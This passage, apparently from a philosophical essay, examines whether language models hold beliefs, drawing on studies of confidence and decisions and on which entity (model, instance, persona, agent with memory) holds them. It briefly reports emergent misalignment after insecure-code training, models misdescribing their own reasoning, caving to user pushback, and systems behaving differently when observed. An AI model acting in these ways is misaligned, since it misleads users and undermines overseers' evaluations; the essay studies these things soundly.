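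A model could be consistent in one kind of decision and inconsistent in another. GPT-4o often bet against its own forecasts, but when users told the models that their answers were wrong, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at keeping confident answers and giving up doubtful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better on this than the small open models. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with how well a model did the task, but only 0.17 with how well its confidence matched its accuracy. With seven models these figures are rough, but they suggest that a model's confidence can match its accuracy without guiding its decisions.

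*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same problem with declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident. In the paper's experiments, models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering when the penalties for wrong answers were high. They lost much more than they would have by declining whenever their stated confidence was too low to justify answering.

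This fits a student who has learned always to write something down and forgets that this exam deducts marks for mistakes. Answering a question she is unsure of doesn't show that she believes her answer. Her habit of answering hides her doubt, though she may still reveal it when asked how confident she is. Similarly, if training has given models a strong habit of answering, their failure to decline is better evidence of that habit than of what they believe.

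In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, reported confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right, which makes the reports harder to interpret.

A builder who says he is sure the roof will be finished by Friday may be making a promise rather than estimating a probability. If a model's "90 percent" likewise mostly expresses readiness to stand by an answer, it will match what the model does next but won't be a good measure of how likely the model takes the answer to be. Because the report comes first, it could also influence the decision if both are in the same conversation. Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate conversations.

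During longer tasks, an agent also has to judge whether it is going to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested was overconfident about this, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this distinction, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

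An agent that says it will probably succeed and keeps working is acting on what it says, even if it is overconfident and then fails. If it said that it would probably fail and carried on without asking for help or trying another approach, that would be evidence of a mismatch between its words and actions, unless it had little to lose by continuing.

### Belief and acceptance in realistic settings

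Even when a system's words and actions agree, they may not express a belief. Friedman and Duede draw on Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. An engineer may believe that a rope can hold 200 kilograms but plan a rescue as if it could hold only 100. In the planning meeting, she will say that the limit is 100 and reject any plan that exceeds it, so her words and actions there fit a belief she doesn't have.

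Friedman and Duede suggest we can tell belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while an acceptance varies with what is at stake. If the engineer only had to lift a box of old newspapers, she would use the rope's full strength. If she believed the limit was 100, she would have no reason to change her plan.

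Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes close to testing this. A model should be readier to recommend screening for kidney disease when missing a case would be worse, but the probability of disease it reports shouldn't change. However, when Smolin and Wilder asked for a probability, they didn't tell the model how bad either error would be. A follow-up could ask for the probability after telling the model that a missed case would be 2 or 19 times as bad as a needless screening. If the reported probability rose with that ratio, it would be more like the engineer's 100 kilograms than an estimate of the risk.

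Friedman and Duede also want researchers to vary much more than the wording of a question, including a model's training and system instructions, the kind of request a user makes, the tools available and the earlier conversation. In the Werewolf experiment, the model read part of a game between other models and answered questions about it. A model that was playing would also have to decide whom to accuse and when to keep quiet, and other players would react to its choices. Smolin and Wilder recommend that future work go beyond the single decisions they studied.

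It is important to separate what a model says about the world from what it says about itself. Friedman and Duede note that models often give misleading descriptions of how they reached an answer or which tools they are using. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) study a similar kind of report by having models choose between two profiles and say which attribute mattered most. Suppose a model recommends an apartment and says that the rent mattered most, but its choices across many pairs of apartments depend mainly on location. The model is wrong about its own reasons, a mistake people also make, but it may still have accurate and stable beliefs about each apartment's rent and location.

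Researchers could use the coding agent to test belief during real work. They could pause it after it has read the comment that says the function returns UTC, and make two copies of the conversation so far. In one copy they would ask the agent how likely the comment is to be right, and in the other they would let it continue with the repair, so that the question can't influence the work. By repeating this with comments of different ages and from more or less careful programmers, they could see whether the agent checks the function's output more often in the second copy when it reports more doubt in the first.

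They could then change the stakes by telling the agent that it is editing either a practice copy of the website or the live site that customers use. An agent that believes the comment is probably right, and cares about avoiding mistakes, should check more often on the live site while reporting the same probability in both cases. Friedman and Duede warn that a system may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, so the two sites would have to look equally real.

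## Whether the dispositions belong to the model, the conversation or the agent

One way to test the coding agent is to ask it in one copy of a conversation how likely a comment is to be right, and see whether it checks the comment in another copy. This test makes sense only if the two copies share a belief. If each conversation has its own beliefs, a difference between the copies needn't be a failure, just as a disagreement between two doctors about a patient needn't be.

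A list of dispositions therefore has to specify whose dispositions they are. Suppose the agent has just run a test and found that `start_time` returns New York time. In this conversation, it will say so if asked and write its code accordingly. In another customer's conversation, the same model will do neither, because its weights haven't changed. If the agent saved a note, it may get the function right in tomorrow's conversation too. If a user asks it to play a careless programmer who trusts every comment, it may say that the function returns UTC.

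Goldstein and Levinstein treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot built on it. This distinction helps, but one chatbot holds many conversations at once, and they can develop very differently.

### The candidates

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a close rival to his view in *Where is the Mind?* and add two candidates based on personas, the characters that models adopt. The table lists these candidates along with the language agent.

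| Candidate | What it consists of | When there is a different believer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An architecture and a set of weights | Only when the weights differ |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | When the conversation moves to another server |
| Virtual instance, or simply instance | The model as it runs through one conversation | In each new conversation, or when another model takes over |
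| Thread | A series of instances that hand on one conversation | In each new conversation |
| Instance-persona | The part of an instance in which one persona is active | When the persona changes, or in a new conversation |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona | When the persona or the model changes |
| Language agent | A model, its program, its memory and its tools | When the memory belongs to a different agent |

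Chalmers looks for a single system that processes what we type, produces the replies and lasts through a conversation. It should also have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model for three reasons: it is an abstract object that may not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next.

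The last reason matters most to a dispositionalist, but it is stronger for some beliefs than for others. An assistant will name Paris as the capital of France in nearly every conversation, so it is natural to credit the model with that belief. The model has no comparable tendency to say where a particular user left her keys.

Hardware is a worse candidate for what has the dispositions, because a company may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine handles many other conversations at the same time. One server could generate a reply telling one user that a meeting is on Tuesday and a reply telling another that it is on Wednesday, with good reason in both cases.

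The virtual instance avoids these problems because it follows the conversation wherever the company processes it. But some products switch models partway through, for example when a question needs more reasoning. Chalmers wants the believer to survive the switch, so he prefers the thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him as saying that one instance succeeds another if it receives the conversation so far as its context. Chalmers compares this relation to memory.

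Congdon objects that a system could switch between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token and would probably still write coherent replies. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each produced by the text so far and one set of weights. But the alternating system could answer follow-up questions and revise its answers, which a single token can't do. If the system stayed coherent, a dispositionalist would have a reason to ascribe beliefs to the whole thread.

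### What carries over within a conversation

Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a chatbot lasts long enough to hold beliefs, and he calls the seemingly lasting character an illusion. The network runs anew for each token, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. As a model processes each token, it stores information that it can use when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers.

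Some of this information resembles a plan. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Before Claude wrote the first word, a pattern for "rabbit" was already active, and it influenced the rest of the line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the stored pattern, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind takes over when the model changes. If the same model moves to another server, it usually has to rebuild its stored information from the transcript, but the result is almost identical, so the plan to end on "rabbit" returns.

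For a dispositionalist, a belief survives a switch of models if the same tendencies remain, even if the stored numbers change. If the transcript shows a test in which `start_time` returned New York time, a capable new model will read it and keep treating the function that way, so this belief survives, as the thread view predicts. An unwritten plan or a piece of general knowledge may not. If the first model places cobalt correctly in the periodic table and the second confuses it with nickel, the thread's answer will change without any new evidence. It is more natural to say that the two models disagree about cobalt than that one believer has changed its mind for no reason.

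### Whether each persona has its own beliefs

Even a single instance can switch characters. Congdon complains that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if he tells it to act as a villain, which makes them look more like predictions about a character than a psychological state.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such roles from personas, which are stable profiles of dispositions that a model can return to. Their best evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment. In one study, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later studies found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice. Pushing the activity along one of these directions produced the trait, and pushing it the other way suppressed it.

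Playing a role seems to change much less. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models imitated historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. A model that answers as Charles Darwin is therefore more like an actor playing him than someone who has come to share his beliefs. An assistant that is only playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, which suggests that the assistant's dispositions persist while it plays the role.

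Beckmann and Butlin also tested what keeps a persona going. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored information from the model's own earlier replies toward the assistant persona, without changing the transcript, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. So changing the stored information can change what a model says even when the transcript stays the same, which also counts against Birch. But they tested only one model and one conversation, and they call the results preliminary.

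On the instance-persona view, that original conversation contained two believers, first the assistant and then the "ghost". The strongest objection is that the ghost has access to everything the assistant learned. Beckmann and Butlin compare the case to that of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. Gage kept his memories, and most people regard him as the same man before and after.

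For ordinary facts, the comparison with Gage seems right. If the assistant has learned that a user's meeting is on Tuesday, the "ghost" will probably say Tuesday too, so there is little reason to count two beliefs. The case for two believers is stronger for beliefs about the system itself, since the assistant and the "ghost" give opposite answers about whether the system is conscious.

The model-persona view treats the assistant in every conversation with a given model as one believer. This explains why the assistant has the same general knowledge and manner across conversations. But if one user tells it that a minister has resigned and another tells it that she hasn't, a single believer may hold both claims at once. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have many branches, and that branches with different experiences could have different beliefs, much as a person's beliefs change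 from year to year. But a person can usually remember last year's view and compare it with this year's. Unless information passes between the two conversations, the assistant can't notice the conflict, so it seems better to credit each conversation with its own belief about the minister.

### Two replies to instability

Instability across prompts makes it harder to credit the model itself with beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies, each implying that the dispositions belong to something different.

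The first reply is that each session produces a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. Its moves make sense given that goal, whatever the agent that wrote the poem wanted.

Dividing a system into many agents can make consistency too easy. If every sentence came from a new agent, no agent would ever contradict itself. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose interpretationist account Beckmann and Butlin summarize, therefore look for coherent believers without dividing the system too finely. Treating each session as a separate agent is reasonable only if that agent answers many different questions consistently. It also doesn't help with a model that gives up a correct answer mid-session because the user keeps objecting.

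Their second reply is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user. If it does, its inconsistent answers would be evidence of lying, and it could have one set of beliefs across all its sessions.

The two replies lead to different predictions about agents. Suppose one user insists that `start_time` returns UTC, another insists that it returns New York time, and the coding agent agrees with both. The agent then sees the same test results in both cases and has to repair each user's website. If it believes the function returns New York time and only wants to please the users, it should write code for New York time in both cases, because neither user will be pleased with a broken website. If its code matches what it told each user, a better explanation is that there are separate agents with different beliefs.

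Goldstein and Lederman combine these replies by proposing that instances share the aims of being helpful, honest and harmless, and take further goals from their prompts. Beckmann and Butlin object that some conversations lead a model into a persona with other aims that nobody told it to adopt.

### Five openings for one case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of the same model differ. Their main experiment showed that one estimated degree of belief could predict a strong model's answers to many separate prompts, which suggests that its instances have much in common. But a model that reasons before answering can reason differently each time and may reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

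They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of the main experiment's three domains. For each case, they asked the model to reason about how likely the claim was, without asking for a number, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 reports per model in each domain.

If instances form their own views as they reason, reports that follow the same opening should be closer to one another than to reports that follow a different opening for the same case. The intraclass correlation measures this:

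ICC = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

V(between) is the variance of the average report across openings, and V(within) is the variance among reports that share an opening. Suppose that for one patient, both standard deviations are 7 percentage points. Both variances are then 49, so the ICC is 49 / 98, or 0.5. An ICC of 0 would mean that the opening made no difference, and an ICC of 1 would mean that it completely determined the report.

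The correlations Smolin and Wilder found were typically around 0.5, so the opening accounted for about half of the variation in a model's reports about a given case. An instance that has already reasoned about a patient therefore tends to have a view of its own. The other half arose after the opening. The probability prompt asked for more reasoning before the number, so answers with the same opening could still differ.

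The ICC of 0.5 in the example does not show that half of a belief belongs to the instance and half to the model. The ICC would still be 0.5 if the standard deviations were 1 point instead of 7, although all the instances would then nearly agree. It also compares only reports about the same case, so it leaves out differences between cases, such as a tendency to give one patient a high number in every report and another patient a low one. We would expect a belief that the whole model shares to appear in those differences.

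A second experiment examined what the instances share. Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 openings per case and collected all 16 outputs from each, including reports and decisions. They predicted decisions from reports and reports from decisions, using evidence from either the same opening or a different opening for the same case. Evidence from a different opening usually had some predictive value, but evidence from the same opening generally predicted better, sometimes much better.

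A person's conclusion can also depend on which evidence she happens to focus on. A juror who notices a gap in the alibi believes that the defendant is guilty, even if she would have acquitted him if she had thought about the fingerprints instead. In the same way, one instance of a model can have a belief that other instances lack.

The experiment could also help decide between the thread and the virtual instance if researchers gave DeepSeek the openings that Gemma wrote. If DeepSeek's reports grouped around those openings much as Gemma's did, the written reasoning would be enough to transfer a view from one model to another, as a defender of threads would expect. If they didn't, much of the view would depend on the model that wrote the opening.

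### Who believes what is in the memory file

Suppose that on Monday the coding agent saves the line "`start_time` returns New York time" in a memory file. On Tuesday, a user opens a new conversation and asks for a calendar page. The program puts the file into the model's context, and the agent converts the times correctly without running a test. On Monday night, did anything believe that the function returns New York time?

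The model itself can't have acquired this belief, because its weights give it the same dispositions as before. An instance can't have held the belief overnight either, because none was running for this customer. But all night the agent would have handled the function correctly if given a task, just as a sleeping woman would look in the fridge if she woke up and wanted a beer. Only the model, the program and the file together had that disposition. Deleting the file would remove the disposition, but connecting the file to another capable model would probably preserve it.

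In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion about people. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes there. They argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

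One objection is that the note works like an office calendar. A worker who checks the calendar learns when a meeting is, and nobody says that she and the calendar already believed it together. Tuesday's instance reads the note the same way it reads a user's message or a programmer's comment, and it can doubt any of them. Until it reads the note, nothing in the system draws conclusions from it. On this account, each new instance forms the belief afresh, using the file only as evidence.

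Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) advises thinking about a language model separately from the system that contains it. Here that means looking at how the system uses the file. If the program loads the note at the start of every session, and the agent relies on it without checking and corrects it when a test shows it is wrong, the note works much like Otto's notebook. If the agent has to decide to search the file and seldom does, the file is more like a reference book on a shelf. In the first case, a dispositionalist can say both that the agent had the belief overnight and that Tuesday's instance has it while it works, because the agent's standing disposition consists partly in what each new instance will do.

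This also weakens the case for Goldstein and Levinstein's concession to Helton that language models might have only occurrent beliefs. Unlike frozen weights, a memory file can change in response to evidence, so an agent can hold a lasting belief and still be able to give it up.

### Starting each session blank

Goldstein and Levinstein worry that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they never build up a lasting set of beliefs as people do. This no longer describes many chat products, which keep notes between conversations. It didn't describe every language agent in 2023 either, since each agent in the Smallville simulation had a growing record of what it had observed.

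But keeping notes is only part of having lasting beliefs. Suppose a programmer changes `start_time` to return UTC, and the agent adds a line saying so but keeps the old one. The agent's code may then depend on which line it retrieves. To test whether a memory feature avoids this, researchers could tell an agent a fact in one session, correct the fact in a second, and in a third assign a task that depends on the fact but doesn't mention it. An agent with a lasting, revisable belief should use the corrected version.

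Notes also preserve less than a conversation does. Within a conversation, a model can use stored information that never appears in the transcript, such as the plan to end a line on "rabbit". A new session usually gets only the text of the notes. Birch describes a conversation as a series of steps connected only by text and similar weights, which fits the connection between an agent's sessions much better than it fits a conversation. The thread view doesn't clearly apply between sessions, because the new session receives a few notes rather than the whole earlier conversation.

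When an agent uses its notes well, the believer is the agent. It spans more than one conversation, but it isn't the whole model, since two customers' agents can run on the same weights and remember different things. The agent can also outlast the model. If the developer replaces the model but keeps the notes, the agent will probably still treat `start_time` as before, though it may answer differently about cobalt.
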